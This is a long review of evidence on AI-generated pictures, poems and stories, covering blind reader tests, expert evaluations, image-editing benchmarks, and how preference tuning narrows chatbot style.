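Artists did better on Alexander's test, but not by much. Professional artists scored 66 percent, and those who also hated AI art scored 68. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that people who called themselves experts in human art averaged 66.9 percent, compared with 59 percent for people with almost no knowledge of it, a difference of about four correct answers out of 50.

An artist friend of Alexander's said the detail in *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway that he especially liked, had no logic to it. The ornaments didn't look like anything, even allowing for wear, and the arches on one side trailed off. She said human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. Her account is persuasive, but this picture is weak evidence that artists see what others miss, because only 9 percent of respondents who hadn't chosen it as their favourite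 thought it was human work.

Rondini and colleagues compared the originality of drawings by people and by an image generator. They gave 27 visual artists and 26 other people a set of abstract shapes and asked them to imagine pictures based on the shapes and draw one. A version of Stable Diffusion, which the researchers had tuned on the human drawings, worked from the same shapes. In one condition its prompt included an idea from a human participant, and in the other it didn't. Then 255 people who didn't know where the drawings came from rated them for qualities such as originality and vividness.

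The artists ranked first. The non-artists and the model given human ideas for what to draw came next, with no significant difference between them overall, and the model on its own came last by a wide margin. The model, Stable Diffusion XL, was already old by the time of the study, so the size of the gap probably no longer holds. The effect of the human ideas is more interesting, because they raised the same model from clearly worst to roughly level with untrained people.

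#### Photographs

Recent tests with photographs give conflicting results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort real photographs from Midjourney images, and their average accuracy was 54 percent. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and the average accuracy was 85 percent.

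The choice of images probably explains much of this, because Pavão deliberately collected difficult cases, as Alexander had done with paintings. Detection rates depend heavily on the model, the subject and how the images were selected, so no single figure describes how well people can recognise AI images. Neither study shows how well people would recognise art made by 2026 models.

### What a paying client still can't rely on

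Some of the best-known failings of image generators have largely gone. In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years an image model could draw complicated scenes with every requested element in place. To pass, a model had to get at least three of five prompts completely right. DALL-E 2 failed in 2022, and DALL-E 3 and Midjourney failed in January 2024. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o passed in June 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the improvement in realism by placing four models' attempts at the same prompt side by side. The prompt was for a university lab presentation about how cells divide, and the attempts date from March 2022 to November 2025.

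Revision has improved too, but is still imprecise. Allen could only accept a Midjourney picture or try again, whereas newer models can edit a picture on request. A client who asks an illustrator to make the coat red expects nothing else to change. An image model typically regenerates the whole picture, using the old one as a guide, so the face or the background may also change slightly, and the next edit starts from that altered version.

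*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models a series of edits to make to the same picture. Another AI model scored each result out of 10 for how well it followed the instruction and how consistent the rest of the picture stayed with the original.

| Model | Followed instruction: first edit | Fourth edit | Stayed consistent: first edit | Fourth edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
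| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 9.53 | 9.79 | 9.06 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 | 9.31 | 9.58 | 8.53 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 8.62 | 8.72 | 7.82 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 | 9.34 | 9.60 | 7.69 |

All four models kept following instructions fairly well while the rest of the picture drifted. Some of the decline may come from outright failures, because a sequence that scored below 6 on either measure got zero for every later edit. Image quality held steady in these models, but *MTEdit* reports several others whose quality falls with each edit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) describes coloured speckle, broken textures and fading contrast that build up over repeated edits. Its proposed training method removed most of these defects, so the problem may be temporary.

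Keeping a character consistent across a series of pictures is a related problem. The heroine of a picture book has to look like the same girl on every page, but the model starts each picture from new noise. Users can supply earlier pictures as a reference or retrain a model on a character, as Appenzeller did with his own face. The editing scores don't measure this consistency directly, but a model that gradually changes a face over four edits of one picture is unlikely to keep it exactly the same across thirty separate pictures.

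Originality is harder to measure, and the most recent attempt has obvious weaknesses. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs, and gave them to six commercial image models. Each brief stated the design's purpose but left its appearance open. An AI judge then scored the models' designs and the award-winning ones separately, without being told which was which.

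Only one model, ArtArk, had a higher average overall score than the prize-winners, with 79.6 against 78.3 on posters and 80.7 against 80.3 on the other designs. The benchmark's code is hosted in an online account under ArtArk's name, so its first place deserves some suspicion. All six models beat the winning posters on visual organisation, which covers layout and legibility, but they scored lower than the prize-winners on creative originality for both posters and other designs. On posters, ArtArk scored 5.8 points lower for originality, and three OpenAI models scored 13.6 to 15.7 points lower.

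An AI judge is a poor substitute for a panel of designers. In Rondini and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o rated the drawings more generously than people did and barely distinguished the artists' work from the machine's. If the newer judge is equally lenient, these scores may understate the real gap in originality. The standard was also very high, since most working designers don't win international awards.

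A distinctive idea for a poster is still not a new style, which is what Boden's transformational creativity would require. Alexander offers one possible counterexample from his test, an AI picture of a strange bird, and says he has never seen a human make a picture of exactly that kind. One picture falls short of a new style like Cubism. Ryan Wise, the hobbyist who generated it, also wasn't working to a client's brief. Most clients want a picture that suits their product and looks professional, so a shortage of new styles matters less to them than a generator that can't turn a coat red without also changing the wearer's face.

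## Poems and short stories in blind tests: general readers and professional writers

Judges' backgrounds matter much more in blind tests of writing than in tests of recognising AI pictures, where knowing a lot about art helped only slightly. General readers have repeatedly preferred machine-written poems and very short stories to human ones, while critics, writing teachers and literary agents have preferred the human work, often by very large margins. Most of these tests used models released between 2022 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but some newer tests show the same split.

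### General readers

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of machine poetry in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024. They used fifty fairly short poems, five by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T.S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They then asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality. The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes this procedure in his critique of the study, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

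In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five machine-written imitations of that poet, and tried to tell them apart. They were right 46.6 percent of the time. Over more than 16,000 guesses, a score that far below half is unlikely to be chance. The journalist Max Read concludes in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that readers could partly tell the two sets apart, but thought the machine's poems were the human ones.

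The five poems that readers thought least likely to have been written by a human were all by human poets, according to Nature Asia's press release *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*. Readers most often mistook Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for AI. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reported that one participant complained that the poem made no sense and didn't come from someone with feelings.

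In the second experiment, 696 other people rated poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. A third of them knew nothing about who had written the poems, and on average they rated the AI poems higher. The rest saw a label, often a false one, saying that the poems were by a person or by AI. Readers who saw the AI label gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written the poems.

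Porter and Machery think readers liked the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. In one imitation of Plath, the speaker calls herself "a fragile, broken yolk", which makes her unhappiness obvious. Porter also pointed out that Dickinson sometimes breaks a rhyme scheme on purpose, whereas the imitations of her never did.

Davis accepts this explanation but thinks the imitations were terrible. One "Chaucer" poem was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one "Dickinson" poem began with a whole stanza of hers, so readers sometimes attributed the poets' own lines to the machine. Most of the others used four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Davis proposes classifying a poem as machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule classifies about 88 percent of the poems correctly. He devised it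 after seeing them, but it also correctly classifies 85 percent of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. He expects readers would have scored very high if they had first seen a few labelled examples.

Readers have shown a similar preference with stories. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) used ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. They had GPT-4o reduce each story to a one-sentence premise and then write a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In their main study, 101 people recruited online read pairs of these stories without knowing where they came from. Asked which story was more enjoyable, they chose the machine's in 67 percent of 505 choices.

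Klinge and colleagues give a margin of error of about four points either way, calculated as if all 505 choices were independent. The choices came from 101 people and only ten pairs of stories, so the real uncertainty is larger. *Bot or not* has the same weakness, more severely. Its many readers judged only three human stories and an AI version of each, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Recruiting more readers makes the results for those stories more precise, but it does little to show how other stories would do.

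### Critics, teachers and a novelist

In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues compared stories written by models with stories from The New Yorker. They first asked a group of eight writers, writing students and teachers how they would judge a story's creativity, and condensed the 126 answers into 14 yes-or-no questions. They grouped the questions under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the four headings of the Torrance tests, which psychologists use to measure creative thinking.

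They then took 12 New Yorker stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and summarised each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. The ten judges were writing teachers, literary agents and writers with master's degrees. Three judges read each group of four stories, without knowing who wrote them, and answered all 14 questions about each story. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for six of the questions and the average for all 14.

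| Question | New Yorker | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pacing right? | 94.4 | 52.8 | 61.1 | 8.3 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94.4 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 16.7 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 91.7 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 2.8 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 91.7 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 88.9 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Is the form original? | 63.9 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
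| Average of all 14 | 84.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 8.7 |

The judges also ranked the four stories in each group and put the New Yorker story first 89 percent of the time. They often disagreed about individual questions, with agreement averaging 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more closely on how many questions a story passed in total, with a correlation of 0.69.

The comparison favoured the human writers in some ways. The New Yorker's editors had already selected their stories, while the models had only one sentence to work from. The models also tended to write stories that were too short, so the researchers had them expand their stories, up to 20 times, until the lengths roughly matched, which probably hurt the pacing. The design helped the models in one way, because a human writer had already invented the plot.

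*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Patricio Pron, an Argentine novelist who has won major Spanish-language prizes. Each made up 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. Pron wrote in Spanish, and the model wrote one version in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 on qualities based on Boden's definition of creativity. Three compared Pron's synopses with the model's Spanish versions, and three compared them with the English ones.

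Pron outscored the model on every quality. He averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice the model's score. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, while the model averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. Critics gave the model's synopses the top mark for creativity eleven times, but no synopsis got that mark from two critics.

GPT-4's marks for originality of style rose by 57 percent when it worked from Pron's titles instead of its own. Its marks for overall creativity also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Pron did slightly better on some qualities with the model's titles, which he disliked so much that he tried to "take them in completely different directions". Marco and colleagues suggest that supplying a title may be enough to count as co-authorship. That seems generous, but the result does show that a few well-chosen words from a writer can noticeably improve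 a model's prose.

One novelist can't represent all novelists, and a film synopsis is an odd form for testing a novelist. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a single plain prompt and didn't try to improve it, so the contest doesn't show the best the model could do.

### Why the two groups disagree

The skill of the human writers may explain part of the split but not all of it, since Porter and Machery's readers preferred GPT-3.5's poems to poems by some of the most admired poets in English.

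The time readers spend on the stories may also matter. Klinge and colleagues' participants spent an average of 22 minutes on the survey. Five pairs of 500-word stories come to about 5,000 words, so even if answering the questions took no time, they read at roughly 225 words a minute, an ordinary pace for reading something once. The New Yorker judges spent two hours or more on four stories and had to justify 14 answers about each. Unlike a clear, emotional story, one that hides its meaning needs that kind of attention.

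Chakrabarty and Dhillon provide the best evidence that the readers themselves differ, because they showed the same passages to both groups. When the models had worked from prompting alone, experts preferred the human passage for quality 82.7 percent of the time, and general readers did so 44 percent of the time. Neither the strength of the human writers nor the length of the texts can explain that gap of almost 39 points. (It nearly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on individual authors.)

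#### Measuring a reader's taste

Marco and colleagues tried to work out what the two groups want, in *The Reader is the Metric*. They first put every reader's scores on the same scale:

preference = (score − reader's lowest score) / (reader's highest score − reader's lowest score)

If a critic's scores run from 4 to 14, a story that gets 9 has a preference of 0.5. This scaling stops harsh and generous markers from appearing to have different tastes. The researchers then paired up the texts that each reader had judged and subtracted one text's 17 measurements from the other's. For each reader, they trained a program to use those differences to predict which text the reader preferred. The measurements that helped most with the prediction formed a profile of that reader's taste.

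The study sorted these profiles into two clusters without using any information about who was an expert. One cluster was mainly experts and the other mainly general readers, while literature students were spread across both.

The general readers tended to like long, complex sentences and a wide vocabulary, as long as the text still scored as easy to read. The experts favoured texts that covered more topics, had a less cheerful tone and bigger swings of mood, and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next. The general readers seem to like prose that looks accomplished and is still easy to follow, rather than simply the plainest text, as Porter and Machery's explanation might suggest.

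Marco and colleagues also calculated how often readers preferred the machine's text in four of the datasets.

| What the readers compared | Judges | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by average writers and a small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Stories about a fight with a pterodactyl, by writing students and 12 models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses by Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 6 critics and scholars | 13.1% |
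| Stories from The New Yorker and three models | Critics and writers | 2.2% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the study's design can't prove it. Each group of readers judged different texts, so the clusters could reflect the texts rather than the readers' expertise. Pron's synopses also had bigger mood swings than GPT-4's, so if a critic preferred them because the ideas were better, the analysis would still show a preference for mood swings. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds associations, not causes.

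#### Guessing the author

Another explanation is that people prefer whatever they think a person wrote. Read argues that preference tests therefore often measure which passage readers think is human. Readers assume that AI writes confusing text, so they take the smooth passage for human work and prefer it. He expects tastes to shift as people learn how chatbots really write, and thinks clumsy prose may become attractive as a sign of a human author.

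This could account for some of Porter and Machery's ratings, since readers who received no label may still have been guessing who wrote the poems. It is a weaker explanation for the flash fiction results, because Klinge and colleagues asked participants only about kitsch and enjoyment, which gave them little reason to think about AI.

The expert tests have the reverse problem, because experts could often tell which texts were AI-written. The New Yorker judges attributed more than 80 percent of the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to AI, and the critics in the Pron contest got better at spotting GPT-4 as they read more of it. Some of their low marks may therefore reflect a dislike of machines. But the New Yorker judges more often took Claude's stories for an amateur's work than for AI, and those stories still passed only 30 percent of the questions, so recognition can't explain most of the large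 gap in scores.

### The kitsch argument

Klinge and colleagues propose that language models write kitsch, which they define as work with the outward features of art, designed to please as many people as possible. They take their criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch appeals to stock emotions, the feelings almost everyone shares about subjects such as childhood, love and family. Its form is competent but conventional, so people recognise the subject at once. It adds nothing to what they already felt about that subject. For example, an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet pleases people who were happy in Paris, and making it a better sculpture would not please them more.

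One of their story pairs shows what they mean. In the human story, Tom sits on a park bench and drinks from a hidden bottle when nobody is passing. In a fragment of memory, he is drunk in a playground, screaming the name Bella while other parents pick up their children and hurry away. The reader has to work out what happened. GPT-4o's story puts Sam in a dark room with a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's stuffed lion. The story explains how she died, calls the truth "unbearable", and ends with Sam thinking that he might honour her memory by changing.

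The experiment may exaggerate the contrast, because GPT-4o wrote the second story from its own summary of the human story, as one of "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", whereas the human writer did not start from a sentence like that.

The argument explains much of what the expert tests found. The models did best on pacing and describing a believable world, which take competence, and worst on hidden meaning and original form, which a conventional story doesn't need. Writers have made similar complaints in other studies. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) list repetition, clichés, missing subtext and predictable, moralising endings, though they add that newer models appear to write better.

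Whether ordinary readers see kitsch in these stories depends on how they define it. In a pilot study with 60 people, the votes for the kitschier story split almost evenly, with 50.7 percent going to the machine's. But the participants had also written their own definitions of kitsch, which fell into four main groups, and the votes differed greatly from group to group. In the main study, the researchers therefore asked everyone to pick one of the four definitions and apply it.

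| What "kitsch" meant to the reader | Readers | Called the machine's story kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more when they called it kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more when they called the human one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
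| Quirky or niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

Only the first two definitions match the academic meaning of kitsch, and barely half of the participants chose either of them. Those participants did find the machine's stories kitschier, as Klinge and colleagues say, but the other half mostly found the human stories kitschier.

The results for "bad art" are nearly true by definition. If kitsch means bad writing, calling a story kitschier means calling it worse, and most of these readers liked the machine's stories better. The results from readers who defined kitsch as easy reading are more informative. When they found the machine's story kitschier, they enjoyed it more 80 percent of the time, which suggests that ease was part of the pleasure. But there were only 17 of these readers, and nobody varied how easy a story was while keeping the rest of it the same.

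Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts stopped favouring the human passages after the models were fine-tuned, so at least some of the conventional prose comes from a particular kind of training. Klinge and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that kitsch is an almost unavoidable result of how companies train these models.

### Newer models

The clearest sign of change over time comes from *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025) by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, who ran much the same informal test twice. In 2023 the human authors did better on the whole. In August 2025 he compared four stories written by ChatGPT 5 with minimal prompting to four by himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. Each story was about 350 words long, and visitors to his blog guessed who had written it and rated it out of five.

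Around 3,000 people voted on the first story, and 1,129 rated the last. The majority was right about three stories and wrong about three, and the vote on the other two was too close to call. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them was rated highest.

Lawrence points out that he and the others write long novels, so flash fiction isn't their strength, and that they wrote these pieces fairly quickly. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* argues that five of the eight stories were atrocious and that the only competent one was by a human. In the winning AI story, a demon licks condensation off a bus stop "as if tasting the air for secrets". If that criticism is fair, ChatGPT beat famous novelists at a form they write badly, and the readers judging the stories didn't mind bad writing.

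In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz that paired five short passages, by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Carl Sagan, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, with Claude Opus 4.5's versions of them. Readers split evenly between the passage from McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and Claude's version of it, according to *Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong.

The quiz has obvious faults. In *AI or Humans?*, the blogger mleddy (2026) objects that Claude also chose the human passages, that not all of them were especially good, and that anyone who reads modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. According to SmarterX, the writer Ben Mauk complained that literature doesn't work in single paragraphs. A novelist may write a flat sentence because of something that happens forty pages later, and readers who see only one passage can't give credit for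 that.

There is less expert evidence about newer models. For *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human and machine scripts for short online dramas. They preferred the human scripts overall, and when they chose a human script, they most often complained about the machine's dialogue. But the only professional screenwriter among them chose the best machine version over the human one in 9 of 15 pairs. Two of the readers had also written the paper, so this is weak evidence for either side.

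In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic's first impression was that the prize-winning AI stories weren't slop but weren't especially good either, which the critic said is also true of much human fiction. This wasn't a blind test, but the verdict was much milder than the one the New Yorker judges gave in 2023.

### Are general readers just bad judges?

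Some critics think these experiments mainly show that most people can't judge writing. About 90 percent of Porter and Machery's participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. But the participants with more experience of poetry did no better at spotting the AI-generated poems.

Readers made similar choices long before language models existed. In the 1920s the critic I.A. Richards gave his university literature students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, a sentimental ballad did well and a sonnet by John Donne did poorly. Some training in literature didn't prevent these choices. Most of the students would presumably have praised Donne if they had seen his name, which suggests that educated taste depends partly on knowing what one is supposed to admire.

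The participant who thought Eliot's satire made no sense had misunderstood the poem, but a reader who understands two poems and prefers the more cheerful one hasn't made a mistake. Davis is sure that the real Whitman is far better than the imitation, yet he concedes that preferring the "cheery, shallow" one may be perfectly reasonable. He also thinks that poets who wrote for a wide audience, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, might have done better against the machine. Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet in the study, sided with the readers, telling The Washington Post that they had enjoyed a poem and that she didn't care who wrote it.

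The general public buys most books, which is the usual reply to the critics, but these experiments are a poor guide to the market. People who hardly ever read poetry don't buy much of it. Participants who are paid a few pounds to read ten very short stories haven't chosen any of them, whereas book buyers usually choose a genre or an author they know and then spend hours reading the book.

Lawrence's test was informal, but it comes closest to a real market. The voters were unpaid and found the test on a fantasy novelist's blog, so many of them presumably read fantasy novels for pleasure. They still gave ChatGPT's stories the higher ratings.

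## OpenAI's 2025 short story and why chatbots write alike

Five months before Lawrence's blog readers rated ChatGPT's flash fiction, OpenAI shared a story by a model it had trained for creative writing. Some well-known novelists admired it and others found it empty. The story's style closely resembled that of a rival company's model, and other studies have found that chatbots repeat one another's plots and names. Preference tuning probably causes much of this sameness, which is hard to remove because nobody has an automatic test of whether a story is good.

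### The story

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman posted a story of about 1,200 words on X, eWeek reported. His prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Altman said it was the first time he had been "really struck by something written by AI". In *They Took MY Job?*, the blogger Zvi reprinted the whole story with selected reactions.

The narrator is a language model. A woman called Mila gives it old messages from Kai, a man she has lost, and asks it to speak as he did. Her visits become rarer and then stop. Along the way the narrator admits that Mila and Kai don't exist and that somebody typed a prompt.

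The prose is full of figures of speech, many of which attach a physical sensation to something abstract. Mila lost Kai on a Thursday, "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday", and grief has become "salt on every tongue". The narrator also keeps commenting on how the story works, first listing its instructions and later describing the scene a proper story would have at this point. The story leaves little implied, and Zvi complained that it was "all subtext as text". Near the end, for example, the narrator explains that its own grief is being unable to keep a loss.

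### What other writers thought

The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) collected the verdicts several novelists gave the Guardian. Jeanette Winterson called the story "beautiful and moving". Kamila Shamsie said she would never have suspected AI if a master's student had handed it in, and that by the third sentence she had stopped examining it and was enjoying it. Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness" in it and compared a reader who feels a bond with the narrator to a bird in love with its reflection in a window. David Baddiel thought the story "genuinely clever" but agreed with those who found much of it "sound without sense". Tracy Chevalier blamed Altman's prompt, saying a request for metafiction was bound to produce "self-referential navel gazing". Dave Eggers was also harsh, according to eWeek.

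People in technology were just as divided. The writer Patrick McKenzie called the story the first moving meditation on grief he had read that was not written by a human. He especially liked the narrator's remark about the engineers who retrain it: "They don't tell you what they take." The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the story "obvious slop" and, when someone challenged him to do better, wrote his own from the same prompt. An OpenAI employee known as Roon, who runs the company's creative writing project, preferred the model's version but admitted he was not objective.

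All these readers knew that a machine had written the story, so their verdicts reflect their views of AI as well as of the prose. Altman also chose which story to publish and didn't say how many others the model had written, so this one is best read as an example of the model's better work. Shamsie's praise is more measured than it first sounds, because she was comparing the model with a promising student, not an established novelist.

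One More Draft's *One Great Paragraph* points out that the story's most discussed phrase, "a democracy of ghosts", comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*. The narrator calls itself this because its answers come from the many people whose words it learned from. Roon said that he would have shared the line if he had seen it on Twitter, while Baddiel was reminded of a Bob Dylan lyric that he considers meaningless. Novelists borrow phrases too, and this one suits a language model rather well, but Nabokov deserves the credit for coining it.

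### What became of the model

When Altman posted the story, he said he wasn't sure how or when OpenAI would release the model, and the company does not appear to have released it. In January 2026 he told developers that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). The company had knowingly given up some writing quality for technical gains.

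The journalist Jasmine Sun recounts an October interview in which Altman guessed that even GPT-7 might only manage the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem". In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) gives three reasons why machine prose is weak: good writing is hard to evaluate, it isn't a business priority, and it depends on life experience. The GPT-5.2 episode supports the second reason. If a company focuses on programming, the quality of its chatbot's fiction reflects the company's priorities as well as what the technology can do.

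### The same flourishes and the same small town

The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's story read much like fiction by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* attributes the similarity to "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for flashy phrases that grab the reader at once. Both models packed their stories with them, as when the OpenAI narrator describes "a prompt like a spell".

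Nostalgebraist doubts that OpenAI copied DeepSeek. *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* suggests convergent evolution, in which two companies that train for people's judgements of "literary quality" in the same simple way may get the same style. This fits how people judge stories they see only briefly. A striking phrase makes a page look accomplished, and a rater who compares two short samples may stop reading before such phrases become tiresome. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, so this explanation is a guess.

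The largest count of repeated plots comes from Rettberg and Wigers (2025) at the University of Bergen. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, they had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt named a nationality and asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story. The stories contained national symbols and themes, but most had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.

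The prompt may have encouraged this, since a writer asked only for "a Norwegian story" might also choose folklore and a village. The model, gpt-4o-mini, was small and cheap even in 2025. Neither point fully explains why stories about 236 different places resolve the same conflict in the same way.

Newer studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one model. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) describes an exploratory study from Elkins's laboratory at Kenyon College, in which Brigham compared five AI systems. The same names, places, jobs and themes kept appearing. Characters in immigrant stories mostly went to Chicago or New York, and Indigenous characters repeatedly looked after the environment, even when the prompt asked the model to avoid stereotypes. Elkins also cites Hernandez Brito, who found that expert prompting changed which conventions appeared but did not reliably make the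 plots seem more varied.

People who use these systems for help can also end up writing alike. Doshi and Hauser reported in *Science Advances* in 2024 that generative AI made individual work more creative but the collective output less diverse. An editor reading a hundred such submissions could find them repetitive even if each writer was pleased with their own.

### How preference tuning narrows the choice

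Gwern, an independent writer on AI, defines mode collapse as the loss of variety that many models show after this kind of training. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern blames it for prose that all sounds like ChatGPT, pictures with "the Midjourney look", and odder effects, such as models that refuse to write unrhymed poems.

Preference tuning has two aims that pull against each other. Developers want the model to produce text that earns a high reward, which is a score standing in for people's approval. They also want it to stay close to the base model, because a model that chases the score alone may end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. A number called β (beta) sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the base model. The best compromise between the two aims has an exact form:

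new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each text is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large changes in relative probability. If β is 0.1 and one text's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Some of the resulting narrowing is deliberate, because developers want bad answers to disappear.

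The formula alone doesn't explain why good answers also disappear. If two openings earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same amount, so their relative chances don't change. A 2025 paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed an additional cause called typicality bias. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, human raters systematically prefer familiar text to novel text, so the tuning data is already biased towards the ordinary.

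A simple way to express this is to split the reward into true quality and a bonus for familiarity, with the base probability as the measure of how familiar a text is:

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The number α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the first formula turns the bonus into an extra power of the base probability, because exp((α/β) × log p) is the same as p raised to the power α/β. The result is:

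new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If raters have no bias towards familiar text, α is zero and the power is 1. Even a slight bias raises the power above 1, so the tuned model produces the text that was most likely under the base model even more often.

Suppose a story could begin in three equally good ways, and raters' bias is strong enough to make the power 3. Because the openings are equally good, the last part of the formula cancels out and only the cubes matter.

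| Opening | Chance in the base model | Cubed | Chance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funeral | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| A phone call | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| A lost dog | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The cubes add up to 0.160, and 0.125 divided by 0.160 is about 78 percent. Two people who ask the base model for a story have a 38 percent chance of getting the same opening, and tuning raises that chance to 64 percent.

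The effect is strongest for rare ideas. A fourth opening that was just as good as the funeral but 50 times less likely in the base model would become 125,000 times less likely at a power of 3, and almost no user would ever see it. This is a serious loss in fiction, where a good opening is worth more if few people would think of it.

Real training only approximates the formula, and the power of 3 is just an illustration. But the account fits the blind tests, in which general readers liked text that was easy to follow, and it is one possible explanation for the kitsch that Klinge and colleagues complained about. It also shows that tuning is not solely responsible, since the base model already began with a funeral half the time.

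### Have critics judged the model or the tuning?

In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern thinks that most literary critics of AI have drawn the wrong conclusion from bad chatbot prose. Gwern agrees that the prose is awful, with its relentless punchy contrasts, but argues that companies made it so by tuning their models for commercial use, and that critics mistake the result of that training for a limit of language models. On this view, a sample of output sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a bad story doesn't prove that the model can't write a good one.

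Gwern's clearest example is poetry. When researchers ask ChatGPT to imitate Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme, it rhymes anyway, and they conclude that language models are inherently bad at poetry. Gwern thinks the more likely cause is a combination of tuning, raters' tastes and the way models split words into pieces. Porter and Machery's machine poems also rhymed so often that Davis could identify most of them from their rhyme schemes and stanzas.

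Other evidence supports Gwern's view. Gwern finds that fiction samples from GPT-3 in June 2020 still read well, although GPT-4 was far better at tasks like programming. Elkins and her colleague Jon Chun fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual writers, including distinctive stylists such as Faulkner and Borges, and the output had recognisable voices and coherent themes. Another of their projects, DivaBot, made unexpected sexual jokes and invited people to "smoke weed". These models were primitive by later standards. The most direct evidence is that the Creativity Index fell by roughly 30 percent after preference tuning, because this concerns the effect of the tuning itself.

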